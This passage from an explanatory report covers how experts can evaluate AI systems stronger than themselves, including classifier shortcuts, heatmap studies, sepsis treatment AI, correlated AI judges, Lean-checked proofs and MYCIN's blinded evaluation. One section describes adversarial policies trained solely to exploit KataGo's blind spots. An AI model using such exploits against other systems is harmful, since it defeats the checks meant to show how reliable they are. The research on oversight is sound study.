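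They most often reported a difference in how dark the spot was. Dermatologists use this sign themselves, and the classifiers mostly used it in the same way. But the classifiers' answers also depended on hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the whole picture looked. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature that treats such background features as common diagnostic signs. Some may be informative, since brown spots on the surrounding skin can indicate years of sun exposure, but a pink tint probably reflects the lighting or the camera.

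The researchers could also check the effect of the pink tint independently, because a computer can change an image's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colour of 20,260 images and recorded each classifier's response. As the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested, the classifier DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, while the app Scanoma rated them as more malignant. DeepDerm's malignancy score fell by as much as 0.17. For most of the other cues, no technique could reliably change one feature without changing others, a difficulty researchers also have with chess positions.

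This method gives experts a much easier task than saying what the classifier "looks for". The dermatologists only had to describe what differed between two pictures, which trained observers can do well. The researchers had made the pictures in a way that connected those differences to the classifier. The dermatologists could also enter anything they saw, whereas a concept probe is limited to concepts chosen in advance.

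The dermatologists could still report only what they noticed and had words for. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that a change too subtle to see can have a large effect on a classifier, and that people may miss patterns specific to AI because of how they are used to seeing. The dermatologists also couldn't always tell what caused a difference. The malignant versions often had darker skin around the spot, especially for a classifier trained only on light skin. The classifier could be responding to skin colour, lighting, or both.

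The dermatologists first judged which image looked more malignant. Scanoma agreed with them most often, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanoma. Closer agreement with experts' impressions therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier is more accurate.

The method depends on convincing images. In 2025, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* reported that experts in the field found its altered eye scans realistic. Its algorithm could, for example, add signs of disease to a healthy retina while preserving the blood vessels that identify the patient.

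### Explanations that didn't protect clinicians

Doctors who use an AI at work see one patient, one prediction and perhaps an explanation, not thousands of matched pairs. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether this is enough for them to notice a faulty model. Their online experiment included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, according to The Hospitalist.

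Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. The first two cases came without AI, to measure normal accuracy, the next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Some of the model predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

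The researchers randomly chose 226 of the participants to also receive explanations, which were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. They made the heatmaps for the biased models as revealing as they could by highlighting areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. For the model biased by age, the heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density. Without AI, the participants were right 73 per cent of the time.

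| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

Diagnostic accuracy was 1.5 points higher with heatmaps for the standard model and 2.2 points higher for the biased ones. If the heatmaps had helped participants recognise the biased models, the second gain should have been much larger, because those models had lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Most of that drop came from participants diagnosing a disease that the patient didn't have.

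Jabbour had expected people to notice such obvious signs. She suggests that clinicians have to understand what the heatmap means as well as look at it. Some participants may also have noticed the strange highlights and followed the prediction anyway. The experiment recorded diagnoses, so it measured how much people relied on the model rather than whether they could identify its fault. The participants weren't specialists in reading X-rays. Radiologists might have done better, although many in Gaube and colleagues' study accepted wrong advice.

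The models in this experiment are old, but the result is mainly about people, and later work gives little reason to think heatmaps have become more useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when a heatmap was added, but the last gain wasn't statistically significant. The neurosurgeons used an ordinary model, so their results don't show whether heatmaps would expose a bad one. The review rated only eight studies, about 16 per cent of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

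DeGrave and colleagues point out a more basic weakness of heatmaps: they show where a model's cue is but not what it is. A pink tint covers the whole picture, so no highlighted region could have revealed it.

### Cues that radiologists can't see

Even a perfect view of a model's inputs won't help experts find a cue that people can't see. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) showed that neural networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, although radiologists know of no reliable sign of it. (The study is better known by the name of Judy Gichoya, first author of the version published in 2022.) The networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99, and of 0.96 to 0.98 on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

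The researchers tried to find out how the networks predicted race from the images. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.52 in two tests, and predicting it from the patients' diseases gave 0.61 and 0.57. Removing information about bone density from the images barely reduced the networks' success. Information about race seemed to be present in every part of the image, and the networks could still find it in images the researchers had cropped or degraded.

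A network can pick up information about race without being trained to recognise it. The researchers took a network that had learned to detect disease, kept its internal features fixed, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The predictions reached an AUC of 0.86. As with a concept probe, this doesn't show that the network used the information for its diagnoses.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that if a model used race to misdiagnose every Black patient, radiologists who saw only the same images wouldn't be able to tell. None of the experiments in the 2021 version of their paper tested radiologists, so their conclusion rests on the lack of any known visible sign of race in the images. It is still a reasonable inference, because radiologists who can't see the cue can't notice that a prediction depends on it.

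Hospitals can find the harm without seeing the cue by comparing a model's error rates for patients of different races. This comparison requires patient records and reliable diagnoses. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the public regulatory documents for approved systems didn't include such comparisons in 2021.

### Wrong, or only unusual?

In the examples so far, the fault was known or someone could test for it. Experts have a harder task when a system recommends something unusual and nobody knows the right answer. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studied this in the treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise it, but they often disagree about how much of each to give.

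The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a program that had learned from hospital records. It sorts patients into 750 states according to their vital signs and test results. For each state, it compares 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and picks the one with the highest estimated chance of survival. Such a program could have the same problem as the pneumonia models, because doctors chose the treatments in the records partly by how ill each patient looked. Critics had already questioned how the program's developers estimated its benefits.

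Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians each treated four patients from real records while thinking aloud. They saw an AI program's recommendation for three of the patients, with or without an explanation, and had no AI for the other. The researchers chose moments when the program's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done in similar cases.

The participants chose the same treatment as the program in about 42 per cent of cases when they could see its recommendation and 33 per cent when they couldn't. These figures come from 72 and 24 decisions respectively, so the difference has a standard error of about 11 points, and seeing the recommendations may have had no effect on agreement. Explanations led participants to rate the program as more useful but not to agree with it more often.

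The recordings are much more informative than the rates of agreement. Seven clinicians never let the program affect their decisions, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Three either followed the program completely or ignored it, depending on how sure they were. The other twelve "negotiated," as Sivaraman and colleagues put it, for instance by giving the fluids but not the drug, or by leaving the drug for later.

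Many of the objections were to the program's departures from normal practice. Eight clinicians expected it to follow the standard guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors. When it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure didn't seem low, one of them said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." That may have been good judgment, but some research suggests that giving vasopressors early can help, and Sivaraman and colleagues say that nobody can know whether the recommendation was better. A clinician who treats every departure from the guidelines as an error will reject a program that has learned something useful along with one that has learned something false.

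Other objections identified a real flaw. One of the program's standard doses was 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The dose arose because the program's developers had divided the records into equal-sized groups. Patients receive little fluid during most four-hour periods, so most groups contained very small amounts. The clinician didn't know this, but was right that no doctor would order such a dose. As with the asthma rule, the complaint was specific, and anyone who knew how the program worked could trace its cause.

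Clinicians also guessed wrongly about why the program made its recommendations. One assumed that a recommendation depended on the pressure in the patient's central veins, then learned from the explanation that it depended on urea in the blood. Without the explanation, the clinician's confident mistake would have gone uncorrected in the recording.

More testing hasn't brought such programs into agreement with doctors. *ABC'S of AI* (2026) discusses OVISS, a later treatment policy that its developers checked on three independent sets of patients and explained by listing the most influential variables. The policy still differed considerably from what clinicians did, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which was wrong.

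### Searching for faults systematically

People may find more faults if they follow a set procedure. One such procedure is the US Army's after-action review, in which a group discusses what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested a version for AI with 65 people who had experience with strategy games but no training in AI.

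The participants watched a program lose a simplified StarCraft II game. The researchers stopped the game at two points and showed everyone a diagram of the program's planning, including the positions it predicted and its estimated chances of winning. The diagrams contained ten known errors. For example, the program predicted that it would face two units of one type when the opponent's only building for that type could produce just one. All ten were based on errors the program had made, though the researchers exaggerated some to make them easier to notice.

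Thirty-three participants followed the review procedure. At each stop they wrote what the program had done, why they thought it had done so, and what they would change. They then had to finish checking each row of the diagram before starting the next. The other 32 wrote only what the program had done and searched the diagram however they liked.

| | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
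| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a known error | 18% | 12% |

The procedure roughly tripled the number of errors people found. A larger share of their reports was also correct, so they weren't just reporting more problems, though the evidence for this second improvement is weaker (p = 0.046). In the puzzle experiments that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, having to give reasons also improved people's performance. But the error-finding procedure combined several changes, so nobody knows whether the questions or the row-by-row search caused the improvement.

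Even with this help, the average participant missed more than three-quarters of the errors. The errors appeared in a diagram of the program's planning, anyone could confirm them from the rules of the game, and the researchers had told everyone to look for problems. A grandmaster who comments on AlphaZero's wins has none of these advantages. Participants needed only ten hours' experience of such games, so professional players might have found more errors.

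Some faults never appear in the games that experts review. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the Go engine whose evaluations of AlphaGo's move 37 were given earlier. The programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at settings considered superhuman. They won by leading it into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same approach worked against other leading Go programs, and the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack.

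After the automated search found the blind spot, human experts could understand it well enough to beat the engines without a computer's help. They had missed it earlier because they hadn't seen the positions that exposed it, not because they couldn't understand them.

### Expert review of features inside medical models

More recent research asks experts about features inside a model instead of its answers. Many of these studies use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's internal activity in simpler parts. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) explains how it works. An encoder *E* turns the activity *x* into a longer list of numbers, and a decoder *D* tries to rebuild the activity from that list:

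$$\hat{x} = D(E(x))$$

Training makes the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original while keeping most of the numbers in the list near zero. Each remaining number represents a feature, which researchers hope corresponds to one recognisable thing. To check, they look at the images that activate the feature most strongly.

*Histoscope* (2026) tested this with two pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope. They looked at panels of images for features taken from a model of bowel tissue, without knowing how a software tool had classified each feature. They judged that 82 per cent of the panels showed a single concept, including all 50 of the features that the tool had labelled as single concepts and 32 of the other 50. Their judgments were therefore clearly related to the tool's labels, though the pathologists were rather ready to see a single concept.

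This kind of review shows that a feature makes sense to a pathologist, but not whether it is a good reason for a diagnosis. If every image in a panel had the same staining fault, the panel would also show a single concept, and a model that relied on it would be using a shortcut. The pathologist can recognise the fault as irrelevant, which an automatic measure of consistency can't do. Researchers would have to suppress the feature to learn whether the model relies on it, as with concepts in chess networks.

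Other researchers are using AI to name features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe features from medical image models. They found that ten features could preserve up to 87.8 per cent of a model's performance on later tasks. A doctor could easily review ten features, but some of the performance they don't preserve may come from a shortcut, especially one that affects few patients. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) call manual interpretation of tissue images a bottleneck and automate it with models trained on images and text.

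Automation lets researchers examine far more features than two pathologists could. But a language model trained on medical writing will tend to describe features in terms doctors already use, and may give a plausible name to a feature that has none. The X-rays that activate a feature for race might look like an arbitrary collection to a radiologist, but researchers could still identify the feature by comparing its activity with the patients' records.

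## What can a verdict show when the system is stronger than its judge?

The doctors who explained the asthma rule knew more about hospitals than the model had learned, but a grandmaster who rejects an engine's move usually evaluates the position less accurately than the engine does. When the two disagree about whether White is winning, the grandmaster is probably wrong. How useful the grandmaster's verdict is then depends on how often each of them errs and whether they make the same errors.

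### Why a perfect system can score 80 per cent

Suppose that an expert and a system look at the same positions and say whether White is winning. The expert is right with probability *p* and the system with probability *q*. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If the expert's errors are independent of the system's, their rate of agreement is

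$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With *p* at 0.8, this becomes 0.2 + 0.6*q*. A perfect system agrees with the expert only 80 per cent of the time, because it disagrees whenever the expert is wrong.

| System | True accuracy | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
| Better than the expert, independent errors | 90% | 74% |
| As good as the expert, independent errors | 80% | 68% |
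| Copies the expert, errors included | 80% | 100% |

A researcher who treated agreement as accuracy would rank the copy highest. Agreement also barely changes once a system is very good. A system that errs 2 per cent of the time would agree with this expert in 78.8 per cent of positions, 1.2 points less than a perfect one. On a test of 1,000 positions, that difference is smaller than the standard error of the agreement rate, which is about 1.3 points.

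If the researcher knows the expert's accuracy, *p*, they can solve the equation for the system's accuracy, *q*, unless *p* is 0.5, when the expert's answers carry no information. But a small error in *p* causes a larger error in *q*. If the expert is right 75 per cent of the time, a perfect system will agree with the expert 75 per cent of the time, and a researcher who assumed the expert was right 80 per cent of the time would estimate the system's accuracy at 92 per cent. When there are many possible moves instead of two answers, people and programs rarely make the same wrong choice by chance, so agreement is closer to *pq*, and a perfect system still can't score above *p*.

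Independence is a strong assumption. Some positions are hard for everyone, and a system trained on human records may have learned human mistakes from them. Let *x* be the share of positions that both get wrong. The system is right when it agrees with a correct expert, which happens in *A* − *x* of the positions, and when it disagrees with a mistaken one, which happens in 1 − *p* − *x*. Adding these gives

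$$q = A + (1-p) - 2x$$

This holds no matter how the errors are related. If *p* and *A* are both 0.8, *x* can be anything from 0 to 0.2, and the system's accuracy falls from 100 to 60 per cent as *x* rises across that range.

The formula also shows that agreement, *A*, underestimates the system's accuracy, *q*, as long as the system is right in more than half of the positions that the expert gets wrong. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, use a version of this condition to test whether a system is more accurate than the average person, without knowing the right answers. They use the system's agreement with the majority vote of several people as a minimum for its accuracy. They then calculate a maximum for the people's accuracy from how often they agree with each other. If two judges each have accuracy *p* and their errors are independent or positively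 correlated, both are right at least *p*² of the time, so *p* can't exceed the square root of their agreement.

Suppose five independent judges are each right 80 per cent of the time. Any two of them would agree 68 per cent of the time, and that rate of agreement implies an average accuracy of at most 82 per cent. Their majority vote would be right 94 per cent of the time, so a perfect system would match it 94 per cent of the time and pass the test by exceeding the 82 per cent limit. Xu and colleagues applied the test to programs that judge the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence follows from another, and concluded that several were very probably better than the average annotator.

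The test can go badly wrong on questions that fool most people. If each of the five judges is right only 40 per cent of the time on a type of endgame, their majority is right just 32 per cent of the time. A system that copies the majority will pass the test easily, even though it is less accurate than the average judge. Xu and colleagues state the assumption that rules this out, but a researcher can't check it without knowing some of the right answers.

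Having a few known answers doesn't let researchers rely on expert opinion for the rest. Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's bias can at best halve the number of known answers researchers need (cited in Kohli 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). The result is about AI judges, but a grandmaster assessing a stronger chess engine is in the same position.

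### How often is a flagged move really a mistake?

Suppose that a commentator flags 90 per cent of a player's errors as mistakes, and also flags 10 per cent of the sound moves. These rates would make the commentator a good judge of most players. If a proportion *e* of the moves are errors, the chance that a flagged move is one of them is

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9e}{0.9e + 0.1(1-e)}$$

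The table works this out for 1,000 moves by players of different strength.

| Moves that are errors | Errors flagged | Sound moves flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% |

The same criticism from the same commentator is probably right about a weak player's move but probably wrong about a strong player's. Approval of a strong player's move is usually right, but it hardly changes what the researcher already believed. If 98 per cent of an engine's moves are sound anyway, the moves this commentator doesn't flag are sound 99.8 per cent of the time.

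The calculation assumes that the commentator catches errors and wrongly flags sound moves at the same rates for every player. Both rates probably get worse as the player gets stronger, because the remaining errors are subtle and more of the sound moves are unfamiliar. If the commentator caught only half of the errors and flagged a fifth of the sound moves, about 5 per cent of the flags would be correct when judging the engine that errs 2 per cent of the time.

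Commentators also single out surprising moves for judgment, so the formula should use the error rate among those moves, which may be very different from the average. In most positions the natural move is decent, and a move that departs from it has more ways to go wrong. A strange move can also come from a bug, or from a position unlike any in the engine's training. But an engine that is much stronger than people will often depart from human practice because it has found a better move. AlphaGo's moves 37 and 79 against Lee Sedol both looked wrong to experts, but only move 79 was a mistake.

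Suppose an engine makes 20 errors in 1,000 moves, and 12 of the errors and 48 of the sound moves look strange. Errors are 2 per cent of all moves but 20 per cent of strange ones. At the original rates, 69 per cent of the flags on strange moves would be right. But experts flag moves partly because they look strange. If the expert flagged half of the strange sound moves instead of a tenth, only 31 per cent of those flags would be right. A researcher who treats a move's oddness and a grandmaster's disapproval as separate evidence of an error may be counting the oddness twice.

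Researchers can measure this error rate without relying on anyone's surprise. A program trained to predict human moves, such as Maia, can pick out every engine move that it rates as very unlikely for a person, and a stronger, unrelated engine can then check those moves. If the engine being tested is already the strongest available, researchers may have to wait for its successor or use endgames that a tablebase covers.

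### When ten judges count as two

Asking more experts seems an obvious remedy. It works well if they err independently, because their errors then tend to cancel. Suppose that *n* judges all have the same error variance σ², and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of *m* independent judges would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

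$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If the correlation *r* between judges is 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. A hundred are equivalent to about 1.98, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/*r*, which is 2.

Judges trained in one tradition can easily make correlated errors, as Joe Sylvester and the three commentators on his double 4 probably did. The chess authors copied one another's verdict on two bishops against a knight, so their *r* was close to 1.

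Kohli measured such correlations among AI judges, which can produce thousands of verdicts cheaply. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. On the 319 pairs where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

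Weighting the models' votes by accuracy, or estimating each model's pattern of errors, recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation. Kohli also reports that human annotators did better than the models, and were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges on the same data. That comparison favours people because the reference answer was itself a human majority, so any mistake that most people share counts as correct.

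Judges can be worth combining even when their errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, the errors of 21 AI judges had an average correlation of 0.36. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but it still did better than any of its members. The correlation was 0.53 between judges built on the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, a pair from one family is equivalent to 1.3 independent judges and a mixed pair to 1.5. A researcher choosing a second grandmaster might likewise gain more from one whose training and style differ from the first's.

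The formula needs the correlation between the judges' errors, not their verdicts. Two perfect judges always give the same verdict because both are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) recommends measuring the correlation separately for items whose true answer is yes and items whose true answer is no, because pooling them makes accurate judges look redundant. The same problem may affect the figures in *RoPoLL* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the scores of 13 AI judges. It concludes that such panels are equivalent to at most two independent judges, or about 1.4 if the correlation is 0.71.

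The formula also leaves out any bias that affects every verdict equally. If all grandmasters rate unfamiliar moves one point too low, their average will be one point too low no matter how many the researcher asks. Measuring the correlation of errors also requires knowing which verdicts were errors. A researcher can measure it on endgames or other seed questions, but experts may share more errors in unfamiliar positions where nobody knows the answer.

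### Claims that a weaker judge can prove

This arithmetic treats a verdict as only a vote, but judges can also show why they are right. If a club player says that an engine's move loses and gives the winning reply to every defence, the player has shown that it loses, regardless of their rating.

Such a proof is harder to give than one good line. If the engine's side has three sensible defences at each of its next four turns, the player needs an answer in all 81 lines. In practice, another strong, unrelated engine can play the defence. Unless the lines reach a tablebase position, the proof could still be wrong if that engine missed a better defence.

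Checking the reason for each flag can remove false alarms even when real errors are rare. The commentator in the table flagged 116 moves by the engine that errs 2 per cent of the time, and 98 of those moves were sound. Suppose the commentator has to give a refuting line with each flag, and the lines hold up for 12 of the 18 real errors and none of the sound moves. The researcher then has 12 established errors and no false alarms, but loses the other six real errors.

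A judge can also find an error without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for sets of answers that can't all be correct. Reflecting a chess board from left to right doesn't change the position's value, provided neither side can still castle. If an engine puts White's expected score at 80 per cent in one version and 50 per cent in the other, at least one estimate is wrong by 15 points or more. Fluri and colleagues found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent boards. They used similar rules outside chess and found GPT-4 forecasting that a sports record would get worse over time, which a record can't do.

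Consistency alone doesn't show that a system is right. A program that called every position equal would pass the reflection test. A lack of refutations doesn't show it either, because judges can refute only the errors they find. People could demonstrate KataGo's blind spot by beating it, but only after a program had found the weakness.

Others can check an expert's predictions, just as they could check Woolsey's list of positions that TD-Gammon played badly. A researcher has no similar way to test the remark "I don't like this move."

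### Mathematics without a panel

Computer-checked proofs take this remedy as far as it can go. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. The checking program couldn't have found the proofs it checks, but neither the author's reputation nor how strange a proof looks affects whether it passes.

In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of them. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a region that mathematicians had never been able to rule out. The mathematician Frank Calegari called it something that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", the Riemann hypothesis, which says where all the important zeros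 lie. A panel of experts asked beforehand would probably have agreed that the result was out of reach, but their opinion has no bearing on whether the proof is valid.

People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended, because a computer can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed this for the collection as a whole. Checking the statements is much less work than judging the proofs. For example, the paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function.

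The papers without Lean proofs depended more on readers. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the release, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Proof can also overturn an expert consensus about what is possible. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers in about *n* log *n* steps. Harvey wrote in an October 2026 note that this bound had been widely believed to be the best possible. Nobody had proved that it was, and an OpenAI model had just found an algorithm that needs slightly fewer steps. Part of the appeal of *n* log *n* may have been aesthetic, since Communications of the ACM reports that computer scientists had found an earlier, slightly slower running time "disturbingly inelegant".

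The experts who believed in the bound had mostly tried the same kinds of method and failed in the same ways, so their agreement was weaker evidence than their number suggested. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) explains that the new algorithm's overheads are so large that it brings no benefit at practical sizes, so the experts' mistake doesn't matter to programmers. But the algorithm still refutes their claim that nobody can do better, because a single counterexample is enough.

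A correct proof establishes one theorem. To measure how good the system is at mathematics, a researcher also needs to know how often it fails. When OpenAI published ten solved problems in August 2026, with Lean versions, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many others it had tried without success. For the October release, OpenAI reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. The model solved or partly solved roughly 9 per cent of them.

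### New to whom?

Lean can't check whether a theorem is new. Miller (2026) complained in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that OpenAI's August papers gave poor credit to earlier work, which can happen even when a proof is valid. A paper can also contain a new result that it doesn't claim. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that an OpenAI model's paper on multiplying matrices contained the answer to a different open problem, and that two outside mathematicians noticed this after the company had published the paper.

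An expert who calls an idea new is reporting that it matches nothing they have seen. Suppose half of a system's ideas are old, and an expert would recognise 80 per cent of those. Then 83 per cent of the ideas the expert calls new really are new. If three experts who had read different things all called an idea new, this figure could rise to 99 per cent, but it would stay at 83 per cent if they had all read the same things. None of them could recognise an old idea from work that was never published.

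This problem arose with an enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026. About 950 copies of its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and picked out a repeating pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern sits beside a known type of enzyme and resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used method of gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the work was done "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

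Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had studied the same systems for his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. He told CNN, which covered the dispute in October, that his unpublished work described the same pattern and that "it is essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He had kept drafts of his dissertation in a private Claude account. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more plausible that existing knowledge and human guidance had played a larger part than the company suggested. Anthropic denies having learned from his conversations, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

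Anthropic could have searched everything in print in good faith and found no match. If Mestre's drafts support his claim, his having seen the pattern outweighs any number of people who hadn't. Dated drafts could test the claim by establishing what he knew and when. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), outsiders couldn't yet compare the two sets of evidence in mid-October.

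There is good laboratory evidence that the pattern exists. During infection by one such virus, the repeats were copied into distinct RNA molecules, so they apparently do something, but nobody knew what. Some biologists therefore objected to the word "discovery", since they regard finding an odd cluster of genes as the easy part. They could accept every fact in Anthropic's account and still reject its verdict on how important the finding was.

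### What a correct verdict leaves open

None of these methods can validate an attribution. The agreement formula requires a right answer for each position, the base-rate calculation requires a count of real errors, and the formula for correlated judges requires a record of when each judge was wrong. A tablebase or a long analysis can supply these for a claim like "this move loses", but researchers have no list of correct answers for scoring experts on a claim like "the engine understands weakened kings".

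Confirming that a chess engine found a winning line is only weak evidence of what the engine has learned, since it can reach the same move in different ways. Similarly, a Lean proof is valid whether the model that wrote it had a new idea or tried thousands of old ones.

Evidence for an attribution has to come from the process that produced the answer. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues provide some for the enzyme finding in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They report session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats, and they link this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is better evidence that Claude noticed the repeats than a biologist's impression would be.

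A transcript of the search doesn't settle how much Claude's result depended on people, because it doesn't show everything the model had absorbed in training or why the scientists chose that family of enzymes to search. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic could test whether their expertise mattered by having people with no knowledge of these enzymes write the instructions, then running the search again to see whether the agents still pick out the same pattern.

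## How should expert judgments be collected and combined?

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. They twice asked specialists to review its advice. The specialists knew it came from a computer, and approved about 75 per cent of it each time. The researchers had hoped for 90 per cent, and couldn't tell whether the gap was due to flaws in the program, prejudice against computers or ordinary disagreement among doctors. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by members of the project, one reviewer doubted that a computer could have "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

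### Two blinded comparisons

In their next study, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*) hid where the advice came from. They gave summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Adding the treatment each patient actually received made ten plans per case. Eight specialists from other institutions wrote down their own treatment for each case, then rated the ten plans, which came in random order and a standard format. They didn't know that one set of plans came from a program.

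The raters found 65 per cent of MYCIN's plans acceptable. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 per cent and the student scored 30 per cent. MYCIN's first place could easily be luck, since it got only two more favourable ratings out of 80 than the best Stanford specialist. A later analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* found that the raters accepted only about 70 per cent of one another's treatments, which shows why 90 per cent had been an unrealistic target.

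Blinding removed prejudice against the computer, but the raters still often disagreed. Two raters judging the same plan agreed only 59 per cent of the time. They accepted 53.5 per cent of the plans overall, so chance would have produced agreement of about 50 per cent, and Cohen's kappa was only about 0.18. For one patient, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the raters had. The other four had added a second drug, and they rated MYCIN's plan unacceptable. So the ratings partly measured how closely a plan matched each rater's own habits.

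Yu and colleagues also checked whether each treatment would have worked against the infection that doctors eventually identified. MYCIN's treatments would have worked in all ten cases, as would those of four other prescribers. This test is closer to ground truth than a rating, but it doesn't penalise overtreatment. The patients' own doctors passed it partly by prescribing several drugs at once, often when one or none would have been enough.

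Decades later, Segler, Preuss and Waller ran a similar comparison with chemists, reported in *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (2017), an early version of a study published in 2018. They tested a program that plans how to make a molecule by working backwards to chemicals that are easy to obtain. For each of nine molecules, they showed 45 chemists two routes with the same number of steps, one from the program and one from the scientific literature. Neither the chemists nor the people running the test knew which was which. The chemists chose the program's route 57 per cent of the time.

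In a second test, the same program competed with an older search method, and the chemists chose the program's routes 68 per cent of the time. This makes the first result more convincing, because it shows they weren't choosing at random.

Segler and colleagues conclude that chemists can no longer distinguish the program's routes from published ones. But they asked the chemists which route they preferred, not which one a machine had planned. A chemist who recognised every machine route and liked about half of them would have produced much the same result. Blinding also couldn't show whether the program's routes work. Chemists had reported making the molecules by the published routes, but the study included no laboratory test of the program's routes, so some of the 57 per cent of votes for the program may have gone to routes that fail.

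### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Researchers have developed several methods for collecting and combining experts' estimates of numbers that nobody can measure yet, such as how much melting ice will raise the sea level. The methods differ mainly in how much the experts influence one another.

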